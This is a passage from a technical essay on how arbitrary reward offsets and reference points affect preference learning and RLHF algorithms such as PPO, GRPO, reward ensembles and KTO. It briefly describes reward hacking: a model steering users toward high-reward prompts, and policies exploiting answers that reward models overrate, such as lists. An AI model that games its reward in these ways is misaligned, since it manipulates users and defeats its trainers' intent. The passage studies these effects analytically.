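The demonstrator's return doesn't change when the policy changes, so it drops out of the direction and appears only in the bracket. The reference point determines which candidates the program learns from. In the red and white example, the raw return of a robot that takes the shortcut is lowest under the candidate that penalizes every cell, and improving under that candidate means keeping the route short. Relative to the demonstrator, the robot's return is lowest under the candidate that heavily penalizes red, and improving under that candidate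 means avoiding the red cell.

Javed and colleagues also write the relative value feature by feature:

vᵢ(π) − vᵢ(E) = Σⱼ wᵢ,ⱼ (μ_π,j − μ_E,j)

If the robot encounters a feature as often as the demonstrator did, the weight on that feature doesn't affect the robot's reward relative to the demonstrator's, however uncertain the weight is. The robot can therefore limit its risk by matching the demonstrator on features whose weights are uncertain. It can do better than the demonstrator by seeking out features that are good under nearly all candidate reward functions and avoiding those that are bad under nearly all of them.

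Their experiments use raw returns, so they don't test this reasoning directly. In one experiment, a robot learned from three comparisons between recorded attempts to pick up trash in a white area while staying out of the grey area around it. The robot trained with BROIL collected an average of 8.4 pieces per episode, while the best of five other methods collected 3.4. It spent an average of 0.1 steps in the grey area, compared with at least 1.2 for the other methods.

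The reward had features for white, grey and trash. If the robot is always in either the white or the grey area, adding the same number to both areas' weights shifts the return of every 100-step episode by the same amount. That shift can still change which candidates count as the worst. It did no visible harm here, and one likely reason is that the reported setting, the best of those tried, was λ = 0.8, which gives most of the weight to an average that needs no reference point.

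In another experiment, a simulated arm had to reach a target and could pass through a region that the demonstrations never entered. The candidate reward functions gave that region weights from −1 to +1. The BROIL arm spent 1.7 steps per episode in the region and 102 at the target, while a method that used the average reward spent 13.5 in the region and 94.5 at the target. The uncertain feature is 0 outside the region, so it was always 0 for the demonstrator. Raw returns are therefore reasonable for this task, because the raw and relative objectives have the same zero on that feature.

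### Pessimism with a reference vector

The same issue arises when the data are comparisons and the candidates are all the weights that fit them reasonably well. Zhu and colleagues define this set as the weights w within a distance f of the most likely weights ŵ. They measure distance so that it counts for more in directions where the comparisons are informative. The matrix that does this is

Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ (φᵢ − φᵢ′)(φᵢ − φᵢ′)ᵀ

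where φᵢ and φᵢ′ are the features of the two responses in comparison i. The planner then rates a policy by its lowest value in the set, relative to a reference vector v:

Ĵ(π) = min_w w·(φ_π − v) = ŵ·(φ_π − v) − f ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(φ_π − v)‖

φ_π is the policy's average feature vector over all prompts, and λ is now a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. The penalty at the end is large if φ_π differs from v in a direction that few comparisons tested. A policy with exactly the features v has no penalty and a value of 0.

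Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most

C √((k + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²) × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖

Here φ* is the best policy's average feature vector, k is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, B is a limit on the size of the weights, and C is a constant. γ is a number that shrinks as the possible rewards grow, not a discount factor. The square root shrinks with more data if λ also shrinks. The second factor measures how well the data cover the difference between the best policy and the reference, so a good reference differs from the best policy only in ways that people have compared.

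Zhu and colleagues show why v is needed using two responses to one prompt, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The responses differ only in the second feature, so comparing them gives no information about the first. With v at zero, the planner penalises the first feature as well, and the second factor in the bound grows without limit as λ shrinks. With v = (1, 0), the first feature cancels and the factor is at most 1. Zhu and colleagues recommend setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

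They also remark that subtracting a constant vector from the features doesn't change the policy and affects only the bound. This is true when the agent maximises reward under a single set of weights. It isn't true of their own planner, because v appears inside the penalty. Let ŵ be (−0.5, 0.5), so that the response (1, 1) looks 0.5 better, and let f be 1 and λ be 0.01:

| Reference vector v | Value of (1, 1) | Value of (1, 0) | Choice |
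|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −10.05 | −10.50 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −0.50 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | −1.50 | (1, 1) |

The estimated advantage of 0.5 is smaller than the margin of error of about 1, so the planner keeps whichever response is the reference. This is the same effect as in the two-action example from inverse reward design. With v at zero, the penalties are 10.05 and 10.00, so nearly equal that they cancel. The planner then chooses using only the most likely weights, which is the method that pessimism was meant to improve on.

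The theorem survives, because it holds for any v and bounds the policy that the planner finds with that v. But an engineer who treats v as a device for the proof, and leaves it out of the program, may get a different policy with a much weaker guarantee. (In this example, the requirement that the weights sum to zero gives the response (1, 1) a reward of 0 under every candidate, which makes it the reference point even if v is zero. The formula with the penalty ignores this requirement.)

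If v is the average feature vector of some policy, the planner measures reward relative to that policy, as BROIL does with the demonstrator. The planner can do the same with nonlinear rewards by subtracting the average reward of a baseline policy's responses. Zhan and co-authors studied reference trajectories of this kind in 2023.

Without such a baseline, pessimism can fail to distinguish between policies. If the candidates include every reward function that fits the comparisons, an adversary can subtract the same arbitrarily large amount from every response's reward without worsening the fit, so the lowest value of every policy is minus infinity. Subtracting the baseline's average reward cancels these offsets and leaves only differences in how the candidates score responses relative to one another.

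For language models, the baseline leads to a simple training rule, which Liu and co-authors derived in 2024. Let the planner choose the policy that does best against the baseline, with the usual penalty β KL(π ‖ π_ref) for departing from the reference policy, while the adversary chooses a reward r and pays for fitting the comparisons badly. If we let the adversary choose first, the best policy for its reward is worth β log Z(x) on prompt x. Subtracting the reward of a baseline response y gives

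β log Z(x) − r(x, y) = −β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

This is the formula for the implicit reward with its sign reversed. Since π_ref is fixed, minimizing the right-hand side makes the baseline's responses more probable, as ordinary supervised training on them does. The complete rule adds this supervised loss to the loss from the comparisons, so choosing the baseline means choosing which responses the model should continue to imitate.

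### When the demonstrator is poor

All these methods give special weight to the demonstrator's behaviour, and demonstrators make mistakes. Sometimes the mistakes do little harm. Suppose a driver gets lost and ends the day with one unit of charge and no deliveries. Relative to that outcome, (1, 0), the lowest values under the two candidates are 0 for staying, 1 for the road and −1 for the shortcut. The robot takes the road, because it is better than getting lost under both candidates. Doing at least as well as this driver is a weak guarantee, but the robot exceeds it.

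A demonstrator's mistake is more serious if it involves something the candidates disagree about. Suppose the map has a dirt route and a lava route to the target, the demonstrator crosses one lava cell by accident, and the robot remains unsure whether lava is worth −10 or +10. The lava route has a value of 0 under both candidates. The dirt route gains 10.1 if lava is bad and loses 9.9 if it is good. Its lowest value is therefore −9.9, so the robot drives through the lava as the demonstrator did.

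The demonstration influences the robot twice, once as evidence about the reward and once as the zero point for measuring returns. Bayesian methods can allow for mistakes in the evidence. Brown and colleagues set β, the demonstrator's assumed reliability, to 10, which leaves room for occasional errors, and their raw-return policy departs from the demonstrated action in one state. With a larger β, the policy follows every demonstrated action. But β affects only which candidate rewards are plausible. Subtracting the demonstrator's return still uses the recorded behaviour as it is, including any mistakes.

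An unrepresentative recording can have the same effect as a bad driver. If a driver usually ends the day at (2, 2) but the one recorded day ended at (3, 0), the lowest values are 0 for staying, −1 for the road and −3 for the shortcut, so the robot stays at the depot. An error e in the estimated feature counts shifts candidate i by −wᵢ·e, and this shift differs between candidates, as it does when the features are re-encoded. More recordings of the same driver would correct this error, but they wouldn't help if the driver usually drives badly.

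Someone who can't demonstrate a task well may still be able to rank several attempts, and Javed and colleagues use such rankings. In the video game Boxing, they gave the program four attempts by a barely trained agent, ranked by score. The BROIL policy scored 23.9 points on average, while the best of the other methods scored 1.7. BROIL used raw returns, so it did not measure reward relative to any of the weak attempts. A relative planner could also use the rankings to choose its reference point, taking the best attempt instead of the average of all four.

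## Reward offsets in the training of language models

Labellers normally compare two of a language model's answers to the same prompt, so their choices cannot determine a constant added to the rewards of all answers to that prompt. Each prompt x has its own constant, written δ(x), and Wu and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by these constants. A single network usually scores all the prompts, so it produces some value for each constant, but that value depends on the network's initial weights and on how it generalises, and no comparison in the data can correct it.

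Suppose one reward function gives an answer about baking a reward of 3 and an answer about tax a reward of 2, while an equivalent function gives them 3 and 7. An engineer who keeps only the answers that score above 2.5 for further training would discard the tax answer under the first function and keep it under the second.

### Why the exact optimum doesn't change

Training usually maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is also the objective that Direct Preference Optimization starts from. Adding an offset δ(x) to the rewards doesn't change the best policy, because it multiplies both exp(r(x, y)/β) and Z(x) in the policy's formula by the same factor. Sampling several answers to a prompt and returning the one with the highest reward also gives the same result with or without the offset.

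This result assumes a single reward function, an optimiser that finds the exact optimum, and prompts that the model can't influence. The last assumption is doubtful in long conversations, where the model's answer affects what the user writes next. A model trained on the total reward over a conversation could increase its reward by steering the user towards prompts with high constants, much as the agents in earlier examples did by prolonging an episode.

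Wu and colleagues conclude that rewards should not be compared across prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, propose asking labellers to compare answers to different prompts. Each comparison constrains the difference between two prompts' reward offsets, and if enough comparisons connect all the prompts, only a single offset for the whole dataset remains undetermined.

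Sun and colleagues have a different reason for comparing answers across prompts, which is accuracy. Labellers make fewer mistakes when two answers differ a lot in quality, and answers to different prompts tend to differ more. In one of their examples, the rewards of answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution and labellers pick the better answer 67.5 per cent of the time. If average quality varied as much between prompts as quality varies between answers to one prompt, labellers would be right in 72.5 per cent of comparisons across prompts. But the argument assumes that all answers have a true reward on one common scale, and it is hard to say what a labeller would mean by calling a poem better than a tax calculation.

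### PPO and the value network

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the default algorithm for this kind of training when Wu and colleagues wrote in 2023. It uses a second network, the value network, to estimate the policy's average reward on a prompt. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus this estimate. PPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

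If the value network's estimate is exact, adding a constant to the rewards raises the estimate by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. But the network's initial weights don't reflect the constant. Wu and colleagues prove that PPO makes different updates under equivalent reward functions when it starts from the same value network.

Their proof uses the way PPO distributes credit. The model receives the reward only at the last token, and PPO passes it back to earlier tokens with a weight that shrinks by a factor γλ per token, where γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. While the value network is unchanged, adding δ to the reward changes the advantage of a token with k tokens after it by (γλ)^k δ. Since δ can be any number, it can make any advantage positive or negative. (The exponent printed in the paper is too large by two, which doesn't affect the argument.)

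The theorem doesn't give the size of the difference. For example, suppose each answer is one token, the policy picks between two answers with equal probability, and the value network's estimate is still 0. The policy has one parameter, the log odds of the better answer. Each sampled answer contributes its advantage times the slope of its log probability to the gradient. The slope is +0.5 for the better answer and −0.5 for the worse one.

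| Rewards | Update if the better answer comes up | Update if the worse answer comes up | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 103 and 101 | 51.5 | −50.5 | 0.5 | 51 |

Adding the same offset to every reward doesn't change the average update, but a large offset makes individual updates noisier. Averaging 4 samples brings the noise down to the size of the average update when the rewards are 3 and 1, but it takes about 10,400 samples when they are 103 and 101.

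A reward offset also changes PPO's updates because PPO limits each round of them, and more samples don't remove this effect. With a typical setting, raising the probability of an answer with a positive advantage stops increasing the objective after a 20 per cent rise, and lowering the probability of one with a negative advantage stops increasing it after a 20 per cent fall. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the better one has a probability of 0.1 before the round. With rewards of 3 and 1 and a value estimate of 0, both advantages are positive, and the limited objective is highest when the better answer reaches 0.12. With the equivalent rewards −1 and −3 and the same value estimate, both advantages are negative, and the objective is highest when the worse answer has fallen from 0.9 to 0.72, which puts the better one at 0.28.

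Both effects fade as the value network learns the level of the rewards. They should do the most harm early in training and on prompts with unusual constants.

P3O, an algorithm by Wu and colleagues, doesn't use a value network. It samples two answers to each prompt and bases the update on the difference between their rewards, so the offset δ(x) cancels. On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's 57.0 per cent of the time. That result can't all be attributed to cancelling the offset, because P3O also treats a whole answer as one action instead of distributing credit over its tokens.

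The average reward in this experiment was −1.195 before reinforcement learning, −0.613 after PPO and −0.302 after P3O. The increases are meaningful because all the models answered prompts from the same test set, so the constants cancel from the differences. The constants do affect the level of each average, so the minus signs are not meaningful.

### Centring the rewards

A simple precaution is to add a constant to the reward before reinforcement learning begins. For a model that summarises text, Stiennon et al. (2020) set the average reward of human-written reference summaries to zero. Ouyang et al. (2022) did the same with their labellers' demonstrations. Rewards are then relative to the demonstrator's average, as in apprenticeship learning, and the value network has a better starting point.

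Shifting rewards so that the reference answers average zero subtracts the same number from the rewards for all prompts. If the reference answer scores 5 on one prompt and −5 on another, the average is already zero, so the shift changes nothing. Removing offsets that differ between prompts requires subtracting a reference reward for each prompt.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, instead build the centring into the training of the reward model. They add a small penalty to the usual training objective:

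η (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

Here y⁺ is the answer the labeller preferred, y⁻ is the other answer, and η is a small positive number. Like a penalty on squared rewards, this penalty moves the zero to the midpoint between the two answers' rewards, but it doesn't have to shrink the difference between them. On a new prompt, the zero still depends on how well the network generalises.

### The group average as zero

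Shao and co-authors introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024. It centres rewards in every update. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers, often 16, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A constant added to every reward for a prompt therefore cancels exactly, and GRPO doesn't need to train a value network.

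GRPO discards the level of the rewards by subtracting their mean. If all 16 answers to a prompt are terrible, the least terrible still gets a positive score. If all 16 have the same reward, whether they are perfect or useless, every score is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the scale of the rewards, even though comparisons contain information about it. Two answers with rewards of 0.03 and 0.01 therefore get nearly the same scores as two with 3 and 1.

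Subtracting the mean also makes it impossible to tell whether a model treats two prompts differently. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, study pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe someone as black or white, or as female or male. They scored identical answers under both prompts of a pair with a widely used type of reward model, trained on comparisons:

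| Average gain in reward | White instead of black prompt | Male instead of female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Answers written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Answers written for the black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

Demir and colleagues split these gains into two parts. The first is a constant of about 0.24 that applies to all answers. GRPO cancels it, and since comparisons within a prompt can't determine such a constant, it isn't evidence that labellers favoured anyone. The second is a bonus that an answer receives under the prompt it was written for, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. This bonus favours some answers to a prompt over others, so GRPO doesn't cancel it, and the policy learns to tailor its answers to race and gender even where they are irrelevant.

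Demir and colleagues penalise the gap between the average rewards for the two sets of answers, scoring both sets under the same prompt after swapping words such as "she" and "he" where necessary. The constant is then the same in both averages and cancels. If they scored each set under its own prompt, the constants would differ. The gap would then be about 0.24 even if the model gave exactly the same answers to both prompts, and the penalty would push the model to change one set of answers relative to the other.

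A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, was trained with each version of the penalty and with plain GRPO. After 1,000 steps, the model trained with plain GRPO had the largest gap on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, and received the lowest marks for equal treatment from three language models acting as judges. The model trained with the same-prompt version received the highest marks. None of the methods kept the model as even-handed as it was before reinforcement learning, although the starting model was also much less helpful. The evidence supports comparing rewards under one prompt, but it doesn't separate the effects of the constant and the word swap.

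### A fixed penalty for unfinished answers

GRPO's centring doesn't help when an offset applies to only some of the answers in a group. This happens when an engineer gives a fixed reward, say −1, to any answer that reaches the length limit before it is finished. The fixed reward avoids relying on the reward model's score for a fragment, which may be unreliable, but it doesn't include the prompt's constant, which is still part of the finished answers' rewards.

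Suppose a group contains two finished answers with learned rewards of 3 and 1, and one unfinished answer with a fixed reward of −1. The table gives their GRPO scores when the reward model adds an offset to its rewards for this prompt. The last column gives the probability of the unfinished answer under the exact optimum, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives all three answers equal probability.

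| Offset | Better answer | Weaker answer | Unfinished answer | Optimal probability of the unfinished answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 | 0.02 |
| −5 | 0.27 | −1.34 | 1.07 | 0.71 |
| +100 | 0.73 | 0.69 | −1.41 | 0.00 |

With an offset of −5, the model learns not to finish its answers. With an offset of +100, it learns to finish, but the scores of the two finished answers differ by only 0.04, so GRPO barely distinguishes good answers from mediocre ones. The exact optimum also depends on the offset, because the model can leave a fragment instead of finishing.

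If rewards are centred on reference answers, the −1 for an unfinished answer means one point below the average reference answer, but only on average over prompts. Two other remedies work prompt by prompt. The engineer can subtract a penalty from the learned reward instead of replacing it, so that the unfinished answer keeps the same offset as the finished ones. If the learned reward for fragments is too unreliable for that, the engineer can set the unfinished answer's reward to one point below that of the lowest finished answer in the group. In the example, the three rewards are then 3, 1 and 0, each plus the same offset.

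### Ensembles of reward models

A policy trained against one reward model tends to find answers that the model overrates. Researchers make this harder by training several reward models and combining their outputs, often conservatively. Each reward model is a candidate reward in the sense of the earlier sections, with its own constant offset for each prompt.

Take two answers, X and Y, and two reward models:

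| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest | Model 2 plus 5 | New lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The minimum selects X before the shift and Y after it, although both versions of model 2 fit every comparison equally well. The mean selects X both times. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean is another common way to penalise disagreement, and with two models it gives the same numbers as the minimum. With three models the median has the same problem, since large offsets can determine which model is in the middle.

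Eisenstein and colleagues introduced the penalty on the sum of two rewards because the minimum and the median are meaningless if reward models have different constants. Had labellers compared X with Y, the penalty would move model 1's rewards for X and Y towards −0.5 and 0.5, and model 2's towards 1 and −1. The lowest values would then be −0.5 for X and −1 for Y, with or without the shift. This works because all the models train on the same pairs and so share reference points. Models trained on different pairs would have different zero points even with the penalty.

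Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a network at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times. The resulting reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 new answers, they gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time.

They then used ensembles of five reward models to select summaries of Reddit posts from a set of samples. The selected summaries beat those of the starting model in 90 per cent of cases when the five differed in their pretraining, 87.3 per cent when they differed only in their fine-tuning, and 85.3 per cent for the average single model. These figures are for the largest models, with each ensemble's scores combined by the mean. The choice between mean, median and more cautious rules made little difference,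 and the mean was usually at or near the top. That favours the mean, which is the only one of these rules that needs no reference point. But these reward models were all trained with the penalty, so the figures don't show how much damage unaligned constants would do.

No choice of zero can help when all the reward models in an ensemble make the same mistake. After reinforcement learning against one ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the human preference data. Every member of the ensemble overrated lists, so even the lowest of their rewards was too high.

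Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources ensembles need and make their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes reward models that share most of their network, ensembles of small add-on modules, and a method that averages the parameters of several reward models into one. The averaged model has one unknown constant per prompt, which cancels from the exact optimum. But an ensemble that subtracts a penalty for disagreement has several such constants, so its members need a common reference point no matter how much of the network they share.

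### The worst-off group of users

The same arithmetic applies when the candidates are groups of people. In 2024, Chakraborty and co-authors proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a reward function for each of several groups of users and trains the policy to maximise the expected reward of the group that gets the least. They aimed to stop a majority's preferences from overriding everyone else's.

If models 1 and 2 in the table above represent two groups, adding 5 to the second group's rewards makes that group appear well off whatever the policy does. A policy trained to help the worst-off group then serves only the first group. Subtracting 5 instead would make it serve only the second. Neither change affects the groups' stated preferences, because comparisons show which answers a group prefers, not how satisfied it is. Without some normalisation, an arbitrary offset from training determines which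 group counts as worst off.

Subtracting each group's average reward under the reference policy from its rewards removes the offsets. If that policy gives X and Y equally often, the two groups' averages are 1.5 and 1. Their gains are then −0.5 and 1 from X, and 0.5 and −1 from Y, so X has the higher minimum. But this method treats all groups as equally well off before training. Suppose the reference model already answers well in English and badly in Welsh. Both language groups start at zero, so a small gain for English speakers counts as much as the same gain for Welsh speakers. Someone who wants to help the groups that are worst off overall, rather than those that gain least from training, needs evidence that comparisons don't contain, such as how often each group gets the help it wanted.

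The scale of the rewards is also a problem. If one group's labellers are more consistent, the Bradley-Terry model assigns larger reward differences to that group's answers, so the same improvement in them counts as a larger gain.

### Measuring against a reference answer

An engineer may also want to combine rewards for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The constants don't matter in a plain sum, because they add up to one new constant per prompt. The weakness of a sum is that an excellent score on one quality can make up for a poor score on the other.

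Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, therefore transform each reward before adding it:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

The transformed reward is u = log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and r_ref(x) is the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt x. Under the Bradley-Terry model, u is the log probability that a person prefers the answer to the reference. If people judge each quality of a given answer independently, the sum of the transformed rewards is the log probability that the answer is preferred to the reference on every quality.

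Suppose one answer beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both qualities, and another beats it with probability 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. The two answers' raw rewards have almost exactly the same sum, so with β = 1 training doesn't favour either. With the transformed rewards, training multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8.

The transformation also limits the reward for improving an answer that is already good. Suppose one answer has a 0.99 probability of beating the reference and another has a 0.999 probability. The raw reward multiplies the second answer's likelihood relative to the first by ten, while the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage because a learned reward model can't reliably tell two such answers apart.

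Without r_ref, how hard the model trained on each prompt would depend on the reward's constant offset, which no labeller influenced. Under log σ(r) alone, rewards of 3 and 1 would raise the odds of the better answer by a factor of 1.3. The equivalent rewards 103 and 101 would leave the odds unchanged, and −7 and −9 would raise them by a factor of 7.4.

Subtracting r_ref removes the unknown constant, but the result depends on the choice of reference answer. The transformed reward is nearly a straight line below the reference and flattens quickly above it. A reference that is too easy to beat therefore removes most of the incentive to improve, while one that is too hard to beat leaves the raw reward almost unchanged. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues use variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, such a refusal would be far too easy to beat, so they sample 64 answers to each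 prompt from the starting model and use the 85th percentile of their rewards. Their transformed sum did better than the plain sum at every strength of the KL penalty, according to an evaluator model not used in training.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. This probability has no arbitrary offset, and 0.5 always means a tie. The goal is a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy.

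Munos and colleagues argue against rewards for more reasons than that they lack a fixed zero. In one of their examples, with three equally large groups of users, two thirds of people prefer answer 2 to answer 1, two thirds prefer 1 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 2. A reward model trained only on comparisons of answers 1 and 2 scores answer 2 higher by 0.69. One trained only on the other two pairs scores answer 1 higher than answer 2 by 1.39. No reference point can fix this, because the differences between rewards depend on which answers the labellers compared. The solution of Munos and colleagues gives each answer a probability of one third.

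### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Chatbot users rarely compare two answers, but they may rate one, and a rating contains information that a comparison lacks. If a reward model estimates the log odds of a thumbs-up, a reward of 0 means that half of the users who rate the answer approve of it. A few dozen ratings can therefore distinguish a pair of answers with rewards of 3 and 1 (95 and 73 per cent approval) from a pair with rewards of −1 and −3 (27 and 5 per cent), even though the rewards in each pair differ by 2. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels of individual outputs, such as whether a summary is factually correct, can go into an ensemble without adjustment.

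The zero point then depends on which users leave ratings. If dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied users, the odds of a thumbs-up among the ratings fall by a factor of ten. Because the reward is the log of those odds, every reward falls by log 10, or about 2.3. If users are more likely to complain about coding than about poetry, the shift differs between prompts, so each prompt again has its own offset, which more ratings won't remove.

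Sun and colleagues also turn comparisons into labels for single answers, marking each winner as good and each loser as bad. They train an ordinary classifier on the individual answers and use its log odds as the reward. An answer that wins half of its comparisons gets a reward of zero, so the reference point is the typical opponent. They argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. Correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several samples, but the policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty also depends on the differences between rewards.

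Single labels cause a further difficulty for methods like Direct Preference Optimization, which train the policy without a separate reward model. The reward equals the implicit reward plus β log Z(x), and the second term no longer cancels when there is only one answer. Suppose β is 1, the reference policy gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and 95 and 73 per cent of users approve of them. If the implicit reward had to match the log-odds of approval without the second term, the first answer, with log-odds of about 3, would need to become e³, or about 20, times as likely as under the reference policy, but its probability can at most double.

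Such methods therefore need an explicit zero. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and co-authors proposed in 2024, sets it using an estimate of the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy. Multiplied by β, this divergence is the average implicit reward of the policy's own answers, so a thumbs-up pushes an answer above the policy's current average and a thumbs-down pushes it below. Binary Classifier Optimization, from the same year, puts the zero midway between the average implicit rewards of the liked and the disliked answers. In practice, each method uses one zero for many prompts. In the example, log Z is 2.43, but it would be higher on a prompt where users approve of almost everything, and a shared zero doesn't adjust for that difference.
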